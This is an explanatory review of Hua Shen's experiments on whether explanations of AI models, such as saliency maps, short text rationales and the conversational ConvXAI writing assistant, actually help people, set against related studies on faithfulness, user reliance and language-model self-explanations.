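# Hua Shen's research on whether explanations of AI models help their users

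## What a model explanation is and how to test whether it helps

Hua Shen is a computer scientist at NYU Shanghai. Between 2020 and 2023, mostly as a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), she tested whether explanations of AI models help the people who see them. Her work belongs to explainable AI (XAI), a field that develops methods for showing people why an AI model gave a certain output. Researchers in the field produce many such methods but seldom test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 XAI papers, or 0.7%, reported a study with human participants. The search relied on terms that suggest a human study, so it may have missed some, but it would have to have missed a great many for such studies to be common.

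In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) discuss an image classifier, a model that assigns each photo a label from a fixed list. It labels a photo of a bathroom "shower curtain", although the photo contains no curtain. They attribute the mistake to a correlation in the training data between the label and bathrooms. Suppose the user also gets a heat map, which highlights the regions of the photo that counted most towards the label. A study of whether the map helped the user would have to settle what counts as help.

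The user may now feel that she understands the error. She may be able to predict that the next bathroom will get the same label, or she may stop relying on the classifier for indoor scenes and end up with fewer wrong labels. The map may also accurately show what the classifier computed, however she interprets it. None of these guarantees the others. Shen and Huang point out that she also has to work out why the system failed. It may be poor in general, in which case she should switch to another. Her photos may be too hard for any computer, or the algorithm may have a bias that gets worse on certain kinds of image. The map is of little use to her if she still can't tell which of these is true.

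### Explaining afterwards and explaining by design

The heat map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model is built. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when much depends on the output, people should instead build models whose own workings serve as the explanation. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Even where it matches the model's outputs, it can misdescribe how the model reached them. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, an explanation could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read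 it would misunderstand the model. Rudin also reports that three readable rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts.

Her case is strongest when the data are a table of meaningful columns. For text, researchers have built models they call self-explaining. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these models as having two parts. An identifier takes a document of n words, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and gives each word a mask value mᵢ of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A classifier then predicts the label from the kept words alone: y = cls(m ⊙ x), where ⊙ multiplies each word by its mask value. The kept words are the rationale, the part of the text the model selects as the basis for its prediction. Training rewards correct labels and typically penalises long rationales.

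The classifier never receives the dropped words, which is an advantage over a heat map drawn afterwards. But the rationale does not show how the classifier combined the remaining words, and the identifier had access to the whole text when it chose them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Attention, a mechanism that weights the words a language model processes, was considered inherently interpretable until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on this.

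Explanations also differ in form, and three forms matter for Shen's work.

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel, which is how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Rudin prints two maps for one photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show where the evidence is in the image but not how the model uses it. Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a word or pixel, by its influence on the output.

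A rationale is roughly the text equivalent of a saliency map for an image. Shen and colleagues describe a film review that a model correctly labels positive from only 20% of its words. Those words, the rationale, include "life-affirming" but leave out the "not" that the reviewer put in front of it. Someone who saw only the rationale would label the review correctly but think the reviewer had called the film life-affirming.

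A counterfactual explanation says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Ideally the explanation names the smallest change that would reverse the decision, though a larger change may be more useful to her if it is one she can make. The explanation doesn't tell her how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues accept this because they want explanations to help people act on a decision or contest it, as well as understand it.

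### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness, a third property, is whether a person can do anything better with the explanation than without it.

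Saliency maps supplied a well-known example of plausibility without faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps at each step. If a map reflects what the model has learned, it should change when the weights are randomized. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same throughout, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM, another common method, passed the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that the choice of tasks had confounded the experiment, and showed on simpler tasks that some of the failures may be artefacts. The verdict on particular methods is therefore open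 to dispute, but the warning against judging maps by eye seems to hold, since neither paper defends that practice.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate usefulness without faithfulness by imagining a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it.

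Which gap matters depends on the setting. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, a judge who takes an explanation for the model's actual reasoning may be worst off when it is convincing but false. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in itself. It also notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with people's, which favours models that highlight text as people do, even if the models process it differently.

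People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful unless they already understand the model, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they delete the highlighted words and check whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Shen's experiments measured people, so they provide evidence about usefulness rather than faithfulness.

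### What to measure in people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, rank tests by their distance from real use. The most direct test has the intended users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and takes a great deal of expert time. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and scores explanations by a formal property such as brevity, which makes sense only if someone has already shown that the property matters to people. Studies that involve people mostly use one of four measures.

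Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and its explanation and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term, the participant sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do with an altered input. In forward simulation, people can often guess the output without the explanation, for example that a good classifier will label a dog "dog". Shen and Huang avoided this problem by asking only about the model's mistakes, where knowing the right answer is not enough. A comparison without the explanation is also essential, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people before and after they see it. Since human studies are slow, some researchers now use language models to make the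 predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that these models can predict outputs without using the explanations, so a high score may be weak evidence that an explanation would inform a person.

Task performance is the accuracy of the person's own decisions with the AI's help. It is the measure closest to what most users want. But an improvement may come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. Studies can separate the two effects by showing some participants only the prediction or, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by showing everyone the prediction and explanation in stages. Even if an explanation improves performance, it may not be faithful, as in the example of the highlighted commas.

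Reliance is about when people follow an AI's advice. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes both as frequent. A study has to count both, because an explanation that makes people warier of all advice will reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance. Text explanations seem to carry a particular risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to accept plausible text supporting an AI's answer without checking it closely, though it also proposes that such text may help users whose trust is too low. Counting reliance doesn't show why people followed or rejected the advice. Someone may reject a wrong answer because she knows the subject, without understanding anything about the model.

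Self-reported understanding or trust is the easiest measure to collect, since participants only rate a statement such as "I trust this AI" from 1 to 5. But misleading explanations can raise these ratings. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that exposed the bias.

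### When the measures disagree

Buçinca and colleagues then ran their own comparison, using 24 photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 75%. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 online participants learned the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. This is forward simulation, which Buçinca and colleagues call a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. In another experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

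| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's decision** | | |
| Accuracy of guesses | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants preferring this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants preferring this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.63 | 0.48 |

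Users preferred the similar plates in the guessing experiment but the ingredient lists on the real task, even though they caught fewer of the AI's errors with the lists. A designer who ran only the guessing experiment would have predicted the wrong preference, and one who followed users' preferences on the real task would have chosen the less helpful explanation. Guessing accuracy was the same with both explanations, so it didn't show which would help users catch more errors.

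Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. In their account, people predicting the AI's answer must study the explanation and prefer the one that takes less work, while people judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. An unplanned result in a follow-up study fits their view. Eleven participants judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the guessing task, presumably because talking made them pay attention.

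The explanations did help somewhat. Accuracy was 0.46 without the AI, 0.68 with only its recommendation, and 0.74 with explanations too, although 0.74 is about what the AI scored by itself. The groups without explanations had only 18 and 19 people, and the study used one easy subject and an invented AI, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other settings. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Given these results, it is hard to treat success at predicting a model, or a liking for its explanations, as proof that people will decide better with them. This caution applies to Shen's two crowd experiments because participants guessed labels and made no decisions of their own.

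### Shen's path and the argument of 2022

Shen studied information security and management science in Beijing before her doctorate in informatics at Penn State. Her NYU Shanghai faculty profile, *Hua Shen*, gives the dates of the doctorate as 2019 to 2023. Her adviser was Ting-Hao "Kenneth" Huang, her co-author on the 2020 paper. She then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan, which is her listed affiliation in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), the review that set out her later framework. She held a second at the University of Washington, where the SCALE Lab lists her for 2024 to 2025. She joined NYU Shanghai as an assistant professor in fall 2025, according to *When AI Says One Thing but Does Another*, the university's article on her recent work about the values of language models.

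In September 2022, while still a student, Shen presented three of her projects as a single argument in an online talk, whose abstract is the University of Notre Dame's *Towards Useful AI Interpretability via Interactive AI Explanations*. She argued that researchers have checked that explanations reflect model behaviour but know little about what people can do with them. Her experiment with rationales found that they do not always help people predict a model's output. To find out why, she and her colleagues compared over 200 papers on explaining language models with a bank of questions that users ask, and concluded that users need several types of explanation. In response, they built ConvXAI, a prototype that gives different explanations in conversation, and tried it out on scientific writing.

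The opening premise is generous, given what Adebayo and colleagues had found about saliency maps four years earlier. An explanation could fail to help simply because it misdescribes the model. The link between the experiment and the survey is also weaker than the abstract suggests, because a mismatch between papers and users' questions may not be why participants guessed badly. Finally, the rationale experiment had people predict labels, while the ConvXAI studies had them write, so a better result with ConvXAI would not by itself show that conversation had fixed what went wrong with the rationales.

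## Experiments with crowd workers on saliency maps and highlighted words

In the 2020 study, Shen and Huang showed people photos that an image classifier had mislabelled and asked them to guess which label it had chosen. The photos came from ImageNet, a public collection sorted under 1,000 labels, and the classifier labelled about 79% of ImageNet photos correctly. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned five cents a photo.

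Each worker saw a photo with its correct label and read that a computer algorithm had mistaken it for something else. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, with a note on how to read each one. Every worker then picked the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options came at random from the rest of ImageNet's labels, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Shen and Huang reasoned that if the maps explain how the classifier works, people who see them should guess its mistakes better than people who don't.

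Three methods produced the maps:

- ExtremalPerturb searches for a small part of the photo that is enough by itself to keep the classifier's output stable. Workers saw three versions, which kept 20%, 40% and 50% of the photo and blacked out the rest.
- GradCAM uses gradients at the classifier's last convolutional layer, a late stage of its processing, to mark the regions that counted towards the label.
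- SmoothGrad makes noisy copies of the photo, computes a gradient map for each and averages them.

The maps made workers less accurate at the task. In the first experiment, workers with maps had an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for workers without them. In the second, accuracy was 0.63 with maps and 0.73 without.

The second experiment had the stricter design. In the first, Shen and Huang split 200 photos into two halves and showed maps with only one half, so the photos with maps may just have been harder. Of the 45 workers, 36 also took part in both conditions and could have carried ideas from one to the other. For the second experiment, they used each of 200 new photos in both conditions and barred workers in one condition from joining the other.

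### Where the drop came from

Shen and Huang also sorted the classifier's errors by hand into five types, based on what had probably gone wrong. They report accuracy for each type but not how much each contributed to the overall drop. The last column below shows these contributions for the second experiment, calculated from their figures by multiplying each type's difference in accuracy by its share of the photos.

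| Type of error | Photos | With maps | Without maps | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 0.57 | 0.52 | +1.1 points |
| Classifier labelled another object in the photo | 20 | 0.74 | 0.71 | +0.3 |
| Classifier chose something that looks similar | 112 | 0.66 | 0.84 | −10.1 |
| Classifier relied on the background | 18 | 0.41 | 0.59 | −1.6 |
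| ImageNet's own label may be wrong | 6 | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.3 |
| All | 200 | 0.63 | 0.73 | −10.6 |

Look-alikes account for nearly the whole drop. The small gains in the first two rows were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that saliency maps help with those errors either.

The same kind of arithmetic applies to the first experiment, where look-alikes made up 28 of the photos with maps and 47 of those without. The gap would shrink from 8 points to about 6 if the group without maps had seen the other group's mix of errors, and widen to about 10 if the mix were adjusted in the other direction. The uneven mix therefore can't fully explain the gap.

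Accuracy on background errors fell sharply in both experiments. This counts against the explanation that maps are no use when the whole object resembles something else because they show where the evidence is. If that were right, the maps should have helped most with background errors, where the location is the clue. There were few such photos (18 in the second experiment), so this may be weak evidence.

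### Did the task measure understanding of the classifier?

The task only partly tests whether workers understand the model, because the other options are random. If the classifier took a wolf for a husky, and the options are "husky", "teapot" and three other unrelated things, even someone who knows nothing about image classifiers would choose "husky". This is presumably why workers without maps reached an accuracy of 0.84 on look-alikes. So part of what the maps disrupted was a way of guessing that required no understanding of the model.

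Still, the shortcut gave the right answer, and the maps led people to use it less. Five workers per condition guessed each of the 112 look-alike photos, and out of 560 guesses per condition, the workers with maps got about 100 fewer right. Whatever the reason for the maps' effect, a user who wants to know what the classifier mistook her photo for would be better off without them.

Another weakness is that Shen and Huang's t-tests treat each photo as one observation and ignore differences between workers. In the second experiment, 42 people made the 1,000 guesses with maps and 63 made the 1,000 without, so a few careless people could have changed the result. This is less of a problem in the first experiment, where most workers did both conditions. The second experiment removed the first one's own flaw, the different photos. Since both experiments found an effect in the same direction, that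 direction seems fairly secure for this task, though the figure of 10 points is less certain.

Shen and Huang offer three hypotheses about why the maps failed. The methods may not capture the classifier's behaviour well enough, saliency maps may be a poor format for explaining it to people, or the methods may work badly just when the classifier fails. They also list limits of the experiment. It tested 400 photos, while the classifier had mislabelled more than 10,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and some workers may have misunderstood the images or options. All five maps appeared on one page, so they may have interfered with each other, and the best one may have gone unnoticed.

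Later experiments give each hypothesis some support. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) discuss Shen and Huang's design and leave out the label names in their own, so that participants can't rely on what they already know. They showed people four GradCAM maps of one ImageNet photo, each for a different unnamed label, and asked which label the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, participants identified its choice 35.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. The maps therefore carry only a little information about the model's mistakes, and most of the success in Shen and Huang's task probably came from the names. The two tasks are only loosely comparable, because the options in *HIVE* were the model's own leading candidates and harder to tell apart. When the model was right, participants identified its choice 48.0% of the time. The higher rate fits the third hypothesis, though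 people may also find it easier to pick a map that covers the obvious object.

The first two hypotheses are harder to separate with a real model, since nobody knows exactly how accurate its maps are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using an invented model. They drew wavy curves in which one hidden peak or valley decided the class, and highlighted a stretch of each curve. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 participants predicted the class of new curves. Accuracy was 0.69 when the highlight was exactly on the right spot and 0.54 when it overlapped by 70%, with chance at 0.50. So inaccurate maps can spoil an explanation. But many people stayed near chance even with perfect highlights, and only 14 of the 51 who saw them could name the pattern. For those who stayed near chance, the problem must be the format or the amount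 of practice.

One experiment from the same year as Shen and Huang's found a small benefit from saliency maps. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 64 people a dozen example photos with the classifier's results, then asked whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photo. Participants who had maps on the examples were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% without maps (p = 0.045) and 50% expected from guessing. Maps may be better suited to learning how a model behaves over several cases, as people did here, than to explaining a single error.

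### How many words do people need?

For their 2022 study of rationales, Shen and colleagues built a self-explaining model called LimitedInk. Earlier models of this type were designed to select the fewest words that still gave the right label, on the assumption that short rationales are easiest for people. Nobody had tested that assumption on people, and doing so required a model that could produce rationales of any chosen length.

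Training minimises the sum of three terms, where mᵢ is again the mask value of word i (1 for keep, 0 for drop):

prediction error + λ₁ Σ|mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ ‖sort(m) − m̂‖

The first term is the classifier's error when it uses only the rationale. The second counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words. The third controls the rationale's length. To keep k words out of n, the procedure sorts the mask values in increasing order and compares them with m̂, a list of n − k zeros followed by k ones. This term is zero only if the mask keeps exactly k words. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

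Some earlier models decided on each word separately, so a rationale could include "life-affirming" but omit the "not" before it. LimitedInk instead draws k times from one distribution over the whole text. On film reviews, it had an F1 score of 0.90 using half the words, compared with 0.91 for a classifier that used the full text and 0.84 for the best earlier self-explaining model. (F1 penalises both missed and false labels.) These results made LimitedInk a fair stand-in for other self-explaining models.

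The human study used 100 film reviews and 110 workers. Workers saw only the rationale, with dots in place of everything else, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. The rationales ran from 10% to 50% of the review. Since any extra words should help, Shen and colleagues compared the rationales at each length with randomly chosen stretches of the same reviews, which had the same number of words in about the same number of pieces. They divided the workers into groups so that nobody could piece a review together by seeing it twice.

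At 10% length, workers' accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk's words and 0.63 with random ones. Workers did better with LimitedInk's words at every greater length. At 40%, their F1 score on positive reviews was 0.81 with LimitedInk's words and 0.71 with random ones. The benefit of extra words levelled off at around 40% of the text, while earlier work on the same reviews had mostly extracted 10% to 30%.

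That is good evidence against making rationales as short as possible, but weaker evidence about whether people understood the model. Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a worker could predict its answers just by being good at guessing a review's sentiment from fragments. Workers in the 2020 study did answer questions about errors, where the model's prediction differs from the correct label.

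The claim that the shortest rationales are no better than random words also rests on a test that compares the labels workers chose, coded 1 for positive and 2 for negative, rather than their accuracy. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but workers could lean towards "positive" in one condition without being any less accurate. The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also impossible if every number is 1 or 2, because the standard deviation then can't exceed about 0.5. The likely cause is a third answer on the form, for reviews that appeared empty. If that answer was coded as 0, the published figures would fit about 16% "empty" answers for LimitedInk and 4% for random words, and part of the difference would come from workers who thought they had nothing to read. This doesn't affect the results at greater lengths, but the two-point gap at 10% is best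 read as no clear difference.

### Decisions instead of guesses

Other groups had people make decisions with an AI's help, and the explanations mostly added little to the AI's answer.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 people guessed the ages of faces in photos. Their average error was 10.0 years unaided and 8.4 years when they saw a model's estimate. Adding a saliency map brought it to 8.0 years, which was not a significant improvement. Some participants got random maps that highlighted the background instead of the face. Their error was 8.7 years, also not a significant change, and they still rated the explanations 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable. Participants seem to have hardly used either kind of map.

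A common objection to such studies is that the AI may be too much better than the person for an explanation to help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. On beer reviews, people alone scored 0.82 and the AI 0.84. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 0.89, and those who saw the words behind the answer highlighted scored 0.88. Across 1,626 participants and three tasks, explanations were never significantly better than a confidence score alone, even when a human expert had written them. They tended to make people accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The exception was a set of book reviews where most of the AI's errors were obvious to people, and highlights improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%.

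The most favourable result comes from *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019), which used Quizbowl, a trivia game where players hear or read a question word by word and try to answer before it ends. The computer suggested answers, highlighted key words in the question and showed passages from its training data. Both the highlights and the passages helped experts and novices. On a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw a passage about his unpaid poll tax answered correctly before the halfway point, while no expert without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. But novices trusted the computer too much. With its explanations, they answered about as early as the experts but less accurately.

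The poll-tax passage is useful because it is about Thoreau, so it would help even a player who had no interest in how the computer works. A saliency map on a face doesn't add information in this way, since the person can already see the face. This may be why explanations helped Quizbowl players but not people guessing ages. It also means that people can score better with explanations without understanding the model better.

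### Models that explain themselves

Unlike the classifiers in Shen's experiments, language models can describe their own behaviour, and many users now get explanations this way, though it is disputed whether these are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations probably don't come from real introspection, and that existing tests of faithfulness suit them badly because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at naming changes that would alter their decisions, but some prompts make the explanations more convincing and less faithful.

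One can set that dispute aside and ask whether the explanations help anyone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

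(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. For example, GPT-5.2's explanation for letting a car run over four men was a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario swapped places.

Much of the gain seems to be of the Quizbowl kind. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the Qwen 3 family fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. The other families showed similar drops, so a model's own explanations have a small advantage. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found the same with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18.

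That study also has a result similar to LimitedInk's. Naming the single most influential word in a passage raised or lowered a predicting model's accuracy by about a point at most, while quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. Short fragments apparently lack the context that both people and language models need.

Training may help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. They then did much better than untrained versions on a new kind of case, saying whether removing a hint would change their answer.

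Language models made the predictions in these experiments, and people may not gain as much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers guessed correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Language models that did the same task on a larger set of questions gained far more accuracy, 15 to 31 points on average.

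## What users ask, and the ConvXAI system built to answer them

An explanation can also fail because it answers a question the user didn't have. Between her two crowd experiments, Shen studied this problem in *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021). She and Huang sorted 218 papers on explaining language-processing models by the form their explanations take, then checked which forms could answer the XAI Question Bank's 43 questions that people might ask about an AI system.

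The papers date from 2015 to 2020 and use twelve forms. Each paper counts as one, divided equally among its forms if it has several. Feature attribution makes up 43.99% of the total, and no other form much more than a tenth. For each question, Shen and Huang added up the shares of all the forms that earlier papers had used to answer something similar. The question "Why is this instance given this prediction?" gets five forms:

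43.99% (feature attribution) + 10.15% (graphs of reasoning steps) + 9.61% (rules) + 7.09% (free text) + 3.86% (training examples) = 74.70%

Only one form of explanation answers the question "Why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?" It is a kind of counterfactual explanation, and only three of the 218 papers offered it. Yet 16 of the 43 questions are about what a system does not or cannot do, and why.

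That is good evidence that researchers had concentrated on one kind of question, but the percentages are rough. A form counts as answering a question if any paper had used it that way, so 74.70% is the share of work in forms that could answer "why", and the share that did may be smaller. The figure for "What would the system predict if this feature changed?" is 46.10%, nearly all of it from feature attribution, although highlighting a word doesn't show what the output would be without it. Free text isn't counted as answering "why P instead of Q?", although a written explanation could easily do so. Matching by form also doesn't measure whether an answer helps. Saliency maps are meant to answer "why this prediction?", but they made people worse at guessing a classifier's mistakes in Shen's first experiment.

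The questions in the bank may also not be the ones users ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started the bank with questions that existing XAI methods could answer. They then extended it by interviewing 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who reported what users of their products wanted to know. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the bank with users themselves, 12 art historians who thought aloud while searching museum collections with an AI tool. The bank lacked 11 of the questions they raised, including what a button does, which museum a picture came from and who made the tool. The survey also gives every question the same weight, however often users ask it, so it can identify neglected questions but not which of them matter most to users.

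### How ConvXAI works

Shen and Huang suggested that designers combine several forms of explanation. Shen did this in ConvXAI, a writing assistant for research abstracts that explains its feedback in a chat window. Two models produce the feedback (Shen, Wu and colleagues, *ConvXAI*, 2023).

The structure model labels each sentence as background, purpose, method, finding or other, with an accuracy of about 75%. It is a version of SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, trained on more than 10,000 labeled abstracts about COVID-19. ConvXAI compares the sequence of labels with typical sequences from the conference the writer has chosen, and suggests changes where they differ. The style model is a version of GPT-2 trained on abstracts from three computer science conferences, and it measures how predictable each sentence is. ConvXAI converts this measure into a score from 1 to 5 by comparing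 the sentence with published ones.

Shen and colleagues first tried an early version on seven people from universities and industry, with a researcher playing the part of the chat agent. It offered eight types of explanation behind buttons. The participants liked having a choice but often found it overwhelming. From their comments and from research on human conversation, the team drew four principles:

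- Multifaceted: the system offers several kinds of explanation, with an overview first and details on request.
- Mixed-initiative: either side can lead, so the system also suggests what to ask next.
- Context-aware drill-down: the user can ask follow-up questions without repeating what came before.
- Controllability: the user can adjust an explanation, for example by asking for two similar sentences instead of three.

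The finished system has ten types of explanation, counted by the question they answer. Four of them are statistics.

| What the writer asks about | What ConvXAI gives |
|---|---|
| Training data, style scores, sentence labels, sentence lengths (four types) | Statistics |
| The models | A description of each model |
| Confidence | The structure model's probability for its label |
| Similar sentences | Published examples from the chosen conference |
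| Important words | The words with the highest attribution scores |
| How to get a different label | A rewritten sentence |
| The suggestion itself | An account of how it arose, with tips on what to ask next |

To show how these work together, Shen and colleagues describe Gloria, an invented doctoral student who is preparing an abstract for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. ConvXAI advises her to give background in her third sentence, where she has stated her purpose. She asks about the data and the models, and decides to trust them. Then she asks which words led the assistant to label the sentence as a purpose.

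A set of rules and a trained classifier assign her question to one of the ten types, or to "other". Her question is about important words, so ConvXAI runs an attribution method on the structure model and puts the result into a prepared reply. The top six words are "examine", "paper", "conversational", "xai", "scientific" and "writing". The first two plausibly signal a statement of purpose, while the rest name her topic. A separate component records the conversation, so she can refer to the sentence as "it" when she asks how to make it describe background. ConvXAI suggests deleting "in this paper, we examine" from the start and adding "is yet to be explored" at the end. After she revises the sentence and resubmits the abstract, the comment disappears.

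The rewrite came from GPT-3, a general language model. ConvXAI had prompted it with 25 labelled sentences, five for each label, and an instruction to rewrite Gloria's sentence so that its label would change. GPT-3 had no access to the structure model's workings, so its rewrite explains that model only if the model gives the rewrite the new label. Gloria finds out whether it does when she resubmits. The rewrite also changes her claim from one about what her paper does to one about what other researchers have left undone.

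### What 13 writers thought of it

In the first study, 13 people with experience of research writing tried ConvXAI and a comparison system called SelectXAI, in random order. SelectXAI has the same kinds of explanation but puts them behind buttons beside the text. All but one participant used their own drafts or published papers. Afterwards, all the participants rated both systems from 1 to 5.

Participants rated ConvXAI higher than SelectXAI for helping them understand the feedback (4.07 against 3.69, p = 0.036) and improve their writing (4.0 against 3.53, p = 0.019). Nine of the 13 preferred ConvXAI. However, only three revised their abstracts, so most of the ratings for help with writing came from people who had not changed anything. All three resolved the problem the system had flagged.

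ConvXAI's higher ratings may be due to features other than conversation. It also suggested next steps and let people adjust the explanations more than SelectXAI did, and participants valued both. A version of SelectXAI with the same suggestions and settings might have been rated as highly. Nine participants found SelectXAI overwhelming, but ConvXAI took more effort to learn because participants couldn't see which questions it could answer. This was especially true for those who knew less about AI.

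One participant said that ConvXAI slowed them down enough to think about what needed explaining. This fits what Buçinca and colleagues suspected, that explanations help when people make the effort to process them. But the ConvXAI researchers encouraged participants to think aloud, which may have made them pay more attention than they would when writing alone.

### More editing, but no better text

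Eight of the 13 participants returned for a second study, so the "21 users" in the paper's abstract are 13 different people, eight of them counted twice. In the second study, the eight worked in pairs on other people's abstracts, recently posted online. Each person rewrote one abstract with ConvXAI and another with SelectXAI, and their partner rewrote the same two with the systems swapped. This gave eight rewrites per system.

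People submitted their text for feedback 10.75 times on average with ConvXAI, against 5.38 times with SelectXAI. Edit distance, a count of the changes between the original and the final text, was 43% higher with ConvXAI. People also rated ConvXAI a point higher for its help with writing. Shen and colleagues then scored the texts with Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, and with ConvXAI's own models. They also hired a professional editor to rate the texts.

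| Average score | Original | With SelectXAI | With ConvXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly (1 to 100) | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| Structure, by ConvXAI's model (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.75 | 4.31 |
| Quality, by the editor (1 to 10) | 6.5 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Structure, by the editor (1 to 10) | 6.5 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

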